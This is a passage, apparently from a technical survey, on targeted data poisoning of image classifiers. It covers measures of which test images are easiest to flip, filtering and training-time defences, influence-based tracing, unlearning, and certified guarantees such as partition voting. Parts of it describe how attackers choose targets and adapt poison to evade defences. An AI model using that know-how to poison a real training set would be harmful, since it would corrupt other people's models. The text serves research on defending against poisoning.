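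The remaining measure is a lower bound on the poison budget, which Xu and colleagues take from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. Suppose an attacker wants training to end at particular parameters $\theta_p$. Training can settle there only if the gradients of the poison images cancel those of the clean images. A single poison image can pull only so hard in the required direction, so the attacker needs at least a certain share of them:

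$$\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\theta_p^\top\,\bar g}{W\big((c-1)/e\big)},\ 0\right\}$$

In this formula, $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the clean training images at $\theta_p$, $c$ is the number of classes, and $W$ is Lambert's function, the solution of $W(a)\,e^{W(a)}=a$. With ten classes, the denominator is about 1.10. Xu and colleagues set $\theta_p$ to the parameters reached by the single step that defines the poisoning distance.

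The three measures need different things:

| Measure | What the defender needs | Computing time on CIFAR-10 | Depends on the wrong label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | Clean training data and the image's true label | 100 training runs, which serve all test images | No |
| Poisoning distance | A trained network | 1.3 seconds per network for nine labels | Yes |
| Budget bound τ | A trained network and the clean training data | About 30 seconds for nine labels | Yes |

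The budget bound τ applies to only one set of parameters. An attacker may flip the target by reaching another set, so the bound doesn't certify that an attack with a smaller budget will fail. Exceeding the bound doesn't guarantee success either. For pictures of ships and the hardest wrong label, τ averaged 0.34% of the training set. The attacks used 1%, but a third of them failed.

### How well the measures predict success

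For each CIFAR-10 class, Xu and colleagues took the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest, and tried to flip them to all nine wrong labels, again with eight victims each. For planes, gradient matching succeeded 93.83% of the time on the low-EPA images and 47.28% on the high-EPA ones. One car image with an EPA of 0.9988 flipped in 22% of attempts, and another with an EPA of 0.6775 flipped in 90%. For cats and dogs, the two groups differed much less because nearly all the attacks worked.

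These comparisons make the measure look somewhat better than it is. Each class has 1,000 test images, and clean networks misclassify dozens of them, so they must usually misclassify many of the 50 images with the lowest EPA. The attacker still needs one particular wrong label, but the network sometimes gives that label without any poison.

Two other experiments avoid this problem. With a frozen feature extractor, Xu and colleagues used only targets that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. Feature collision succeeded on 28.4% of low-EPA images and 1.2% of high-EPA images, and Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 94.7% and 49.8%, respectively. They also tried to get images of planes classified as birds, using planes that a clean network trained from scratch had classified with very high confidence. Planes with an average EPA of 0.9955 flipped 46.8% of the time, while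 those with an average of 0.9249 flipped 90.5% of the time. The clean network was slightly more confident about the second group, so its final confidence would not have helped find the vulnerable images.

High-EPA targets needed a much larger poison budget to flip about as often as low-EPA targets. In a test with ten images in each group, altering 0.1% of the training set flipped the low-EPA targets 70% of the time. Altering 5%, fifty times as many images, flipped the high-EPA targets 72.5% of the time. In a separate test on dogs, both groups flipped more than 96% of the time with a budget of 1%, and the difference appeared only with smaller budgets. At 0.1%, the low-EPA targets flipped 66.2% of the time and the high-EPA targets 26.3%.

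The poisoning distance and the budget bound are meant to predict which wrong label is easiest to reach, but do so only roughly. For each class, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong label that attacks reached most often with the one they reached least often. Both measures ranked the two correctly in eight of the ten classes, but the average values for the two labels differed by less than the usual variation between images. The choice of label also matters less than the choice of image. For planes, attack success averaged 74% with the easiest label and 57% with the hardest.

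Most of this evidence compares extreme cases. On randomly chosen targets, Xu and colleagues found correlations as weak as −0.144 and −0.095 between their measures and the success rate, too weak to help much in ranking ordinary images.

EPA was also much less predictive on TinyImageNet. The first version of the paper counted a small test on that dataset, with four images in each group, as confirmation. The revised version lists TinyImageNet as a limitation and suggests that having more classes, with more overlap between their features, makes predictions less stable during clean training. These experiments also used a different network, VGG-16, and calculated EPA from 8 training runs instead of 100, so the number of classes may not be the only cause.

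### Why images that are hard to learn are easier to poison

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, offer a theoretical reason for the pattern. Suppose the most efficient learning method needs $n$ clean examples to classify a particular test image correctly. They conjecture that with a training set of $N$ examples, no defence can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that with $N/n$ poisoned examples, a random sample of $n$ training examples contains one poisoned example on average.

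With 50,000 training examples, an image that needs 100 of them to be classified correctly could withstand hundreds of poison examples, while one that needs 5,000 could withstand only about ten. Wang and colleagues proved this relationship for several simplified problems, including one in which each class forms a round cluster.

The conjecture assumes a much stronger attacker than the benchmark does, one who may insert and remove any examples. An attacker limited to invisible changes in correctly labelled pictures would usually need more poison. The conjecture also concerns the best possible learning method, so it does not predict how often gradient matching will flip a given picture in a ResNet-18. But it does explain why the same poison budget can be ample for one target and far too small for another.

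### Using these results to test and defend a model

The number of different targets matters more to an evaluation than the number of retrainings. In Xu and colleagues' tests on planes, the success rate for a given wrong label varied between images, with a standard deviation of 35 to 42 percentage points. An average over ten random targets therefore has a standard error of 11 to 13 points, however many models are trained on each poisoned dataset. Comparing two attacks on the same targets removes much of this noise.

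The evaluator should also measure how often a clean network already makes the mistake the attacker wants. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), which deals with backdoor attacks, reports that networks trained on clean labels classified 6.1% of dogs carrying the trigger as cats, but only 0.1% of trucks carrying it as deer. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023), which studies groups of similar test examples, leaves out any group whose error rate is already above the attacker's goal. It ranks the others by how many poison examples they require, which separates hard targets from easy ones better than a success rate at a single large poisoning budget.

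Whether the average or the worst case matters depends on the attacker. A smuggler who needs one particular suitcase to pass has to flip the prediction for that image, however hard it is. An attacker who would settle for any of a thousand errors can also calculate EPA and use it to pick an easy target.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a defender with limited time calculate EPA for the most important test images, then check the low-scoring or especially sensitive ones against the most dangerous wrong labels. The defender could send those predictions to a person or investigate where the training data came from. Someone who has only downloaded a finished network can still calculate the poisoning distance.

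This works only for images the defender has in advance, such as the faces of a building's staff. EPA also requires the true label. A variant in the revised paper replaces it with the label that the networks predict most often during training. That label was right for 99.55% of the 2,000 test images with the most stable predictions, but for only 46% of the 2,000 with the least stable.

A more serious difficulty is that the clean training runs need clean data. If the dataset already contains poison aimed at an image, the networks may learn the wrong label for that image, and the scores then describe the poisoned model. A defender could use an older, trusted copy of the data instead.

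Gradient matching flipped even the high-EPA planes in almost half of its attempts, so images with a high EPA score still need checking. Ruling out an attack within a given budget requires a certificate.

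## Defences that filter data or change training, 2019 to 2026

A developer can search for altered images before training, train in a way that weakens their effect, or trace a wrong prediction back to the images that caused it. The designers of these defences tested them mostly on feature collision, the polytope attacks and backdoors. Some also tried gradient matching, which amounts to the influence formula without its Hessian, but none used poison from Koh and Liang's attack or from Infusion.

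### Looking at the images

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies to see whether people can find poison images by eye. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, poisoned a tenth of the pictures in each, using a different attack for each set, and gave each set to three inspectors. The inspectors saw each picture with its label and had to decide whether it was clean and matched the label.

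The inspectors caught about 92% of the poison when the attacker had changed only the labels, but less than 14% when the attacker had changed only the pixels. They also flagged 9% of the clean pictures, so they were only slightly more likely to flag a picture with altered pixels than a clean one.

The five pixel-only attacks in this study were all backdoor attacks, so the 86% does not cover poison aimed at a single target image. There is no obvious reason why such poison would be easier to see at a similar perturbation bound. However, CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues leave open whether people do better with larger ones.

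### Comparing an image with its neighbours

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses the network's features to detect poisoning that people can't see. The filter compares each training image's label with the most common label among the $k$ training images with the closest features, and removes the image if the two labels differ.

This defence works well against feature collision. If a picture of a frog has been given the features of a target aeroplane, its closest neighbours are mostly aeroplanes, so the majority label among them is "aeroplane". The other poison images nearby also have the label "frog", but they can't form a majority if $k$ is more than twice the number of poison images. The defender doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend a $k$ between one and two times the size of a class.

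They tested the filter only on attacks that had succeeded without a defence. It removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and 0.6% of the clean images, and all the attacks then failed. Against Convex Polytope, it removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. A simpler filter, which removes the images farthest from the centre of their class, caught 509 of the 510 Convex Polytope poisons but only 395 of the 800 feature-collision ones.

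Two conditions helped the filter. First, the networks that supplied the features had been trained on clean data, and a developer who trains from scratch on suspect data has no such network. Second, the classes were the same size. When the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the others, there were sometimes too few genuine neighbours to outvote the poison. Duplicating images in the smaller class before filtering solved this.

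Gradient matching doesn't move the poison images towards the target in feature space, so it avoids the pattern that Deep k-NN relies on. Geiping and colleagues found that their poison images lay among the clean ones. They altered 2,000 of the 5,000 images in one CIFAR-10 class and applied an outlier filter that removed 500 images from that class. On average, the filter removed 248 poison images, while random selection would have removed 200. The large share of poison made detection harder, because altering 40% of a class also shifts the average against which outliers are judged. With their usual budget of 1% of the training set, poison would have made up 10% of the class.

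### Starting from images known to be clean

Many defences need a small set of trusted clean images for comparison, and that set has to be very pure. Zeng and colleagues tested a backdoor detector that found 99.95% of poison images when it learned from 100 clean images. After they replaced one of the 100 with a poison image, it found 3.11%.

Their own method, META-SIFT, tries to find clean images in a dataset that nobody has checked. It assumes that a model trained on clean images will do badly on the poison. The method gives each training image $z_i$ a weight $v_i$ between 0 and 1 and looks for weights that solve

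$$\max_{v}\ \sum_i (1-v_i)\,\ell(z_i,\theta(v))\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta(v)=\arg\min_\theta\ \sum_i v_i\,\ell(z_i,\theta)$$

This is a two-level problem like the attacker's, except that the defender chooses which images to trust instead of which pixels to change. The lower level trains a model mainly on the images with high weights, and the upper level searches for weights that give this model a high loss on the other images. META-SIFT approximates the solution by alternating small updates to the model and the weights. It repeats this several times, applying random crops, rotations and blurring to the images, and averages the weights. The images with the highest averages form the trusted set.

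In every CIFAR-10 test, including one with feature collision, the 1,000 images the method chose contained no poison. Zeng and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks, in which the attacker makes further small changes so that the poison has a low loss or scores well with the filter. The 1,000 images still contained no poison. None of these tests included gradient matching, whose poison might not have the unusual loss that the method relies on.

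META-SIFT can reliably identify only about 5% of a dataset as clean, which is enough to support another defence but too little to train a good model. When Han and colleagues instead discarded the 1,000 images it ranked least likely to be clean, they removed an average of at most 105 of the 500 poison images in any setting.

### Starting from a few confirmed poisons

SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, also uses examples of poison. Its default reference set on CIFAR-10 has 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A neural network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, turns every image into a vector of 256 features. For each remaining training image $x_i$, SAGE computes

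$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

where $j$ runs over the reference images, $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the features of the two images, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. The result is a weighted vote in which similar reference images count for more, and the constant $\tau$ sets how much more. SAGE removes the image if $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5.

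Because the set contains ten times as many clean images as poisons, a candidate must be clearly more similar to the poisons than to the clean images. If it has one similarity to both poisons and another to all 20 clean images, the first must exceed the second by at least $\ln(10)/\tau$. The paper gives $\tau$ as about 13 in one place and 3.5 in another, so this gap is about 0.18 or 0.65.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with several other defences, including EPIC, which drops images whose gradients are unlike the rest during training. The following results are for gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with ε = 16 and 500 poison images, averaged over 20 trials:

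| Defence | Images removed | Poison images among them | Success rate | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| META-SIFT ranking, used in reverse | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

SAGE found almost all the poison and discarded less than 1% of the clean images. EPIC discarded 40% of the training set but caught only 12% of the poison, much less than if it had discarded the same number of images at random.

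The attack success rates are harder to interpret. Deep k-NN left 461 of the 500 poison images in place, yet the success rate fell from 95% to 10%. Test accuracy fell by almost five percentage points, although the filter had removed fewer than one image in 200. Removing so few images is unlikely to explain either change. The defended networks were probably also trained differently from the undefended ones, in a way that lowered both accuracy and attack success. Part of the drop from 95% to 5% under SAGE may have the same cause, so the number of poison images SAGE found is better evidence of how well it works than the success rate is.

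Across all three single-target attacks and all three perturbation bounds, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average, and at most 5% of the attacks succeeded. With 20 trials, even zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. With a frozen feature extractor, SAGE lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 2 points. On TinyImageNet it found only 126 of 250 poisons, and Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 30% to 10%. Four clean-label backdoor attacks still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time against SAGE.

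How realistic SAGE is depends on where the two confirmed poisons come from. If 1% of a dataset is poison, someone with a perfect test would have to examine about 200 random images on average to find two, or about 2,000 if 0.1% is poison. Inspectors as accurate as those in Zeng and colleagues' study would not help much. Given 10,000 images, including 100 poisons, they would flag fewer than 14 poisons and about 900 clean images, so at most 1.5% of the flagged images would be poison.

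A developer is more likely to have confirmed poisons after an attack is discovered, for instance when a source is known to have supplied altered pictures. SAGE could then find the remaining poisons before the developer trains a new model. It is much less suited to checking a dataset that nobody has reason to suspect. The clean references also need to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose them at random instead, SAGE needed about five confirmed poisons and removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

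An attacker who knows about SAGE could make the poison images less similar to one another, so that a defender with two of them would learn little about the others. This would probably make each image less effective. Han and colleagues discuss this attack but did not test it. They also did not test what happens if one of the supposedly clean references is a poison image.

### Changing how the model trains

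Differentially private training limits how much any single image can affect the model, and can formally guarantee that limit. At each step, the program shortens any image's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, then adds random noise to the total. The developer needs no clean reference images and doesn't have to know what the poison looks like.

In 2020, Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images altered by up to 16 grey levels. To push the success rate of gradient matching below 15%, they had to add so much noise that the network lost over 20 percentage points of accuracy. They capped the length of each batch's total gradient rather than each image's gradient. This limits a single image's influence far less tightly, so their result mainly measures the effect of the noise.

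The attacker can also adapt. Geiping and colleagues added the same kind of noise and gradient limit while designing the poison images, drawing new noise at every step. They found that even this simple change worked well as a counter-attack.

Random crops and flips take much less computation, but poisons made by gradient matching are already designed to work despite them. Geiping and colleagues also resampled the altered picture by interpolation at each step, so the poison had to work after some blurring as well as movement. Rounding to whole grey levels can erase the half-level changes of the 2017 attack, but not changes of several levels.

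Adversarial training works on the network's sensitivity to small changes. At each step, the program first looks for the change to each training image that most increases the loss, then trains on the changed images:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big((x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i),\,\theta\big)$$

Developers normally use adversarial training against test-time adversarial examples. It should also hinder feature collision and polytope attacks, which need small pixel changes to cause large changes in features.

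Peri and colleagues tested adversarial training with ε = 8 and found that it stopped 98.6% of Convex Polytope attacks, which is impressive because those attacks can change pixels by up to about 25 grey levels. Average test accuracy was 85%, compared with 94% for the same networks with ordinary training. Deep k-NN had stopped all the same attacks with almost no loss of accuracy, so Peri and colleagues recommend adversarial training only if the developer also needs protection against altered test images. The network had learned its features from clean data before it saw any poison, so the test is weak evidence about training from scratch on poisoned data. It also doesn't show how well an attacker would do by designing the poison on adversarially trained proxies.

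### Tracing a prediction back to its causes

The defences so far must work without knowing the target image. A developer who suspects a particular prediction can use influence estimates to find which training images pushed the model towards it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) built a defence on this idea in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*.

They first had to correct a bias. Late in training, the model fits most poison images well, so their gradients are small and ordinary influence scores rank them as unimportant. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore divide each gradient by its length. With $\theta_k$ the parameters at saved checkpoint $k$ and $\eta_k$ the learning rate, their score is, up to a constant,

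$$v_i=\sum_k \eta_k\,\frac{\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta_k)^\top\,\nabla\ell(z_t,\theta_k)}{\|\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta_k)\|\,\|\nabla\ell(z_t,\theta_k)\|}$$

Here $z_t$ is the test image with the label the model gave it, which is the wrong label the attacker wanted if the attack succeeded. In that case, the fraction is the cosine that gradient matching is designed to increase, computed for one training image at a time. An attacker who aligns gradients this way is likely to raise the scores that would reveal the poison.

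The same scores can reveal which test image is the target. An ordinary test image depends a little on many training images, while a successful poisoning attack gives the target a small group of extremely influential ones. To measure this, Hammoudeh and Lowd standardise the scores for each test image:

$$\sigma_i=\frac{v_i-\mathrm{median}(v)}{Q(v)}$$

$Q$ measures the spread of the scores and, unlike the standard deviation, is hardly affected by a few extreme values. The method then ranks the test images by their highest standardised scores, leaving out each image's top few so that a single odd training image doesn't cause a false alarm.

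To repair the model, the method removes the training images whose scores exceed a cutoff, retrains, and repeats until the model no longer gives the target the suspect label. The attack's success rate on that image falls to zero by construction, so the useful measures are how much clean data the method removes and whether the model stays accurate.

For images, they tested the method against the Convex Polytope attack, with 50 poison images among 25,000 training images. The method ranked the true target first in about three of four cases. On average, removing about 33 of the 50 poisons and five clean images was enough to correct the prediction, and test accuracy did not change. This method removed 0.02% of the clean images, while Deep k-NN had removed 4.3% in its own test against the same attack. The method also found nearly all the poison in a text attack and in a speech backdoor.

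Hammoudeh and Lowd then gave the attacker a second goal, to keep the influence score low while flipping the prediction. The average rank of the true target worsened only slightly, from 1.16 to 1.28, and the repair still removed very few clean images. The attacker had to estimate the score from four proxy networks, so an attacker with more computing power might do better. The method can also miss an attack that needs only a few poison images, or one that poisons so much of the data that the poison no longer stands out. An attacker might also add data that makes the method delete too many images. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest setting a limit on removals and having a person investigate if the method exceeds it.

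The developer also has to decide correctly that the prediction is wrong. If the method flags a correctly classified image, the repair procedure would delete the training images that best support the right answer until the model misclassifies that image.

Influence is much less useful without a suspected target. Zeng and colleagues ranked each training image by its influence on its own loss, in a dataset where 10% of the dog pictures were feature-collision poison. Of the 100 dog pictures that looked safest by this measure, about 92 were clean, compared with the 90 expected from a random choice. The calculation took over five hours of GPU time.

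*Delta-Influence* (2024) provides the most direct evidence on gradient matching. The method starts from a misclassified test image, changes the image and its label, and looks for training images whose influence drops sharply. Retraining without those images left the attack success rate below 5% for gradient matching and the two backdoor attacks tested, on both datasets. Influence estimates can therefore detect poison made by aligning gradients, even when it looks normal in feature space.

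### Removing the damage without retraining

Retraining a large model after every discovery is costly. Unlearning methods instead adjust the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. The influence formula suggests one way to do this. To remove a set $S$ of training examples, the developer can move the parameters to

$$\hat\theta+\frac1N\,H^{-1}\sum_{z\in S}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

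The result is only as good as the straight-line approximation, which fell well short for a removal in the two-point regression example.

Unlearning also depends on finding the poison first. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) studies backdoors where the developer has found only some of the poison images. Even full retraining then fails, because the new model learns the trigger from the remaining poison. The paper's method uses only the known examples to remove the trigger's effect from the trained model. It lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the earlier method it builds on.

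Attacks on a single target may be easier than others to undo by removing only some of the poison images. Hammoudeh and Lowd corrected the predictions for their targets after removing about two thirds of the polytope poisons, and SAGE lowered the attack's success rate on TinyImageNet by removing half of the poisons. In Geiping and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the attack still worked after a random half of the training set was removed, but this left the proportion of poison images about the same.

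Identifying every poison image doesn't guarantee that a developer can repair the model. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, assuming that the developer had identified all the poison. The results varied considerably with the type and size of the attack. One method preserved the model's accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled images, but not when removing 5,000. These tests used false labels and backdoors, not invisible changes aimed at one image.

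An attacker can also increase the computation that unlearning requires. Some methods track the error in their approximate updates and retrain the model when the error grows too large. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack by Marchant and colleagues that exploits this rule. The attacker contributes examples whose removal causes unusually large errors, then asks the developer to delete them. Each request can push the error over the limit and force the retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid.

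## Guarantees and their limits, 2020 to 2026

The defences so far stopped the attacks that researchers tried, but an attacker can always try something else. A certificate rules out a whole class of attacks at once. It is a proof that no change to the training data within a stated budget would have altered a particular prediction. Let $D$ be the training set, $\mathcal{T}(D)$ the set of all datasets the attacker could turn it into, and $\hat\theta_{D'}$ the parameters after training on $D'$. A certificate for the test image $x_t$ establishes that

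$$\text{label of } F(x_t,\hat\theta_{D'})=\text{label of } F(x_t,\hat\theta_{D})\quad\text{for every } D'\in\mathcal{T}(D)$$

A guarantee is hard to prove because it must cover every change the attacker could make. With ε = 8, a single CIFAR-10 picture has up to $17^{3072}$ altered versions, a number with almost 3,800 digits, so nobody can check them all by retraining. Checking only some would not give a guarantee, because the attacker could use one that was left out.

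To certify a prediction, researchers calculate a limit on the damage that any allowed change to the training set could do. A certification method is sound if it never certifies a prediction that an attack could change, and complete if it certifies every prediction that no attack could change. Most methods are sound but incomplete, so a prediction without a certificate may still be safe. A certified prediction may also be wrong, because the proof shows only that no allowed attack could change it. Papers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images whose predictions are both correct and certified.

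A defender can use a certificate even if the dataset already contains poison. If the attacker's changes fit within the certificate's budget, so do the changes needed to undo them. The certificate therefore covers the original clean dataset, and training on it would have given the same prediction.

### The first certificates for single predictions

Earlier guarantees concerned average accuracy, so an attacker could still change the prediction for a particular test image. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) gave the first certificates for individual predictions, against an attacker who flips training labels. Suppose a defender trains many models, each on a copy of the data in which every label has a small chance of being flipped, and predicts by majority vote. If the majority is large, an attacker who flips a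 few labels can't overturn it, because the original and attacked datasets produce nearly the same mix of noisy copies. For a linear model on fixed features, Rosenfeld and colleagues could calculate a bound on the vote without training all those models.

On a dog-and-fish task the same size as Koh and Liang's, a smoothed model classified 81.3% of test images correctly with a guarantee that flipping up to 23 training labels would not change those predictions. An attacker who could flip 23 labels could change more than 99% of an undefended model's test predictions.

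Rosenfeld and colleagues' proof keeps the features of all training images fixed and varies only the labels. They suggest that their defence also covers clean-label attacks, because changing an image until its features no longer match its label is equivalent to changing the label. The proof does not establish this, because a poison image changes the features.

### Voting over partitions

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, certify predictions against any change to a limited number of training images. They divide the training set into $k$ partitions that share no images and train a separate network on each. Every network votes on the class of a test image, and the class with the most votes is the prediction.

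An image's partition must depend only on the image itself, so that an attacker can't move other images between partitions by adding one. Levine and Feizi sum the image's pixel values, divide by the number of partitions, $k$, and use the remainder as the partition number. They also sort the images before training and fix the random seeds, so that the same partition always produces the same network.

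Adding or removing one image then affects one network and at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If class $a$ wins with $v_a$ votes, the prediction cannot change as long as the number of insertions and removals is at most

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{v_a-\max_{b\ne a}\big(v_b+\mathbb{1}[b<a]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[b<a]$ is 1 if class $b$ has a lower number than class $a$, and 0 otherwise. It accounts for ties, which the lower-numbered class wins.

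Suppose 250 networks vote on a picture, with 140 votes for "cat", 90 for "dog" and 20 for other classes. The gap is 50, so inserting or removing 25 training images can at most produce a tie at 115 votes each. Ties go to the class with the lower number, which in CIFAR-10 is "cat", so "cat" still wins and the certificate covers 25 changes. If the votes were reversed, "dog" would lose the tie and the certificate would cover only 24.

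An edited picture counts as two changes because the attacker removes the original and inserts a new version, which may belong to another partition. The certificate therefore covers 12 edited images in either case. If the attacker could only edit pictures in place, a defender could assign them to partitions by their position in the dataset. Each edit would then affect only one network, and the same 140 votes would be enough to certify 25 edits.

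The example is more favourable than most real cases. With 250 networks on CIFAR-10, each trains on about 200 pictures and is right only 35% of the time, which corresponds to an average of 88 correct votes. Levine and Feizi report the number of insertions and removals at which certified accuracy falls to 50%:

| Dataset | Networks | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
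| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |

On CIFAR-10, nine changes cover four edited pictures out of 50,000, and the accuracy is more than 20 points below that of an ordinary network. Using more networks allows larger certificates in principle, but each network is trained on fewer pictures and votes less reliably. A certificate can cover at most half as many changes as there are networks. To cover 500 edited pictures, or 1,000 changes, a defender would need at least 2,000 networks, each trained on about 25 pictures, and all of them would have to make the same prediction.

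The certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. The defender can then learn features from all the pictures and divide up only the labels. With 1,000 networks, this version of the method certified half of CIFAR-10 against 392 flipped labels at an accuracy of 89%. It offers no guarantee against invisible poisoning, in which the attacker changes the pictures.

Later versions improve the vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains the networks on overlapping subsets. Another method, Run-Off Election, adds a second vote between the two leading classes. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (2024), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin tested Run-Off Election with 250 networks against gradient matching on CIFAR-10. Run-Off Election reduced the attack's success rate from 65%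 to 10%, but accuracy was only 70.2%. These success rates describe one attack and are not part of the guarantee.

### The most poison any defence could tolerate

Better voting may never improve these certificates by more than a constant factor if the Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang and colleagues is true. Under the conjecture, if the best possible learner needs $n$ clean examples, no defence can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned ones in a training set of size $N$.

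The reasoning starts with two possible sources of training data, one in which the target image is a cat and one in which it is a dog, that produce the same examples except for a small share $s$. A learner needs about $1/s$ clean examples before it is likely to see one that distinguishes the sources. But an attacker can make $N$ examples from the first source look exactly like data from the second by changing about $sN$ of them. So if the learner needs about $n$ clean examples, the attacker needs to change about $N/n$.

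Wang and colleagues proved the relationship for two artificial problems besides the case of round clusters. In the first, the learner already has a perfect feature extractor and only has to match labels to clusters of images. With $c$ classes, this takes on the order of $c$ clean examples, and an attacker who controls about $1/c$ of the training set can defeat any defence. In the second, the learner must memorise each input's label, so it needs far more examples and so tolerates far less poison.

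Partition voting comes close to the conjectured limit. If each network trains on $n$ examples, there are $N/n$ networks, and the number of certified changes is $N/n$ times half the winner's margin, measured as a share of the vote. A defender can therefore improve the guarantee by finding networks that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues did this by changing the training settings and using stronger data augmentation. Their networks reached the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 with half the data, so they could use twice as many partitions, and the number of certified changes roughly doubled. On traffic signs it more than tripled. Doubling the nine changes in the table would give eighteen, enough to cover nine edited images, because each edit counts as two changes.

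*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) objects that the conjecture may overestimate the power of attacks on overall accuracy, because the poison needed for one test image may not work for another. This objection doesn't apply to attacks on a single target image. But the conjecture assumes an attacker who can insert and remove any examples, so a defence might still guarantee more against one who can only change pixels by a few grey levels.

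### Bounding every model that training could reach

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, use the perturbation bound directly. Their method trains one ordinary network and keeps track of how far the attacker could have moved each parameter. It stores a lower and an upper limit for every parameter, which are equal at the start because the attacker can't change the starting weights. For each batch of $b$ images, it then does the following:

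1. Calculate the range of possible outputs for each image, given the current parameter limits and pixels that may move by up to ε.
2. Work backwards through the network to find the range of possible gradients for each image.
3. Combine these ranges, assuming that the attacker has altered at most $P$ images in the batch.
4. Take a training step with the highest possible gradient to find the new lower limit for each parameter, and with the lowest possible gradient to find the new upper limit.

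For the third step, let $u_i$ be the highest possible gradient of image $i$ for a given parameter if the image is clean, and $\tilde u_i$ the highest if the attacker may alter it. The upper limit on the batch's average gradient is

$$\frac1b\left(\sum_{i=1}^{b}u_i+\text{the sum of the } P \text{ largest values of } \tilde u_i-u_i\right)$$

After training, the method uses the parameter limits to calculate the range of each class's score for a test image. It certifies the prediction if the predicted class's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other class.

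The two-point regression example shows both how this works and why the limits become too wide. Start with θ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, and let the attacker move the second input anywhere between 0.91 and 0.99. The model still classifies $x=1$ as +1 as long as θ is positive. Applying the four steps repeatedly gives these limits:

| Training step | Lowest θ | Highest θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0045 |
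| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.0090 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.0134 |
| 4 | −0.0007 | 0.0179 |

At the fourth step, the lower limit becomes negative and the method can no longer certify the prediction, although no allowed input makes θ negative at any point in training. Even with the second input at 0.99, θ rises steadily towards 0.0051. The lower limit is too low because the method combines the lowest θ with a gradient that is possible only at the highest θ. In a large network, similar errors build up across all parameters and steps. The method also allows for the attacker choosing a different set of $P$ images for each parameter, which no real attacker could do.

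Sosnin and colleagues got useful guarantees mainly with large batches and few passes through the data. Their main image experiment distinguished normal from abnormal retinal scans. They first trained a small network with two convolutional layers to resist small pixel changes, then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing a new disease. With about 500 altered scans per batch and ε above 0.02 (about 5 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1), certified accuracy fell below the network's accuracy before this retraining. This budget is far larger than partition voting's on CIFAR-10, but the task had only two classes and one trainable layer.

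The guarantee depends on fixing the starting weights, the order of the images and settings such as the learning rate. A defender can record all of these for their own training run, so the assumptions are reasonable for certifying one finished model. If they train again with a new random seed, they need a new certificate.

The method usually adds less than twice the ordinary training time. In a comparison on flipped MNIST labels, it took a few seconds. Partition voting with 3,000 networks took about 20 hours but gave stronger guarantees at every budget tested.

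### Exact certificates for very small models

To measure how much precision the parameter limits lose, Sosnin and colleagues trained a 10-parameter classifier on 128 points and let the attacker flip one label. The total width of the limits was 339.7 with the fast method, which took two seconds, and 15.3 with an exact method, which took 54 minutes.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, extend the exact method to cover the model's test predictions as well. They write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. A mixed-integer program is a problem in which some unknowns can take any value in a range and others must be whole numbers. For each training example $i$, a variable $s_i$ is 1 if the attacker alters the example and 0 if not, with

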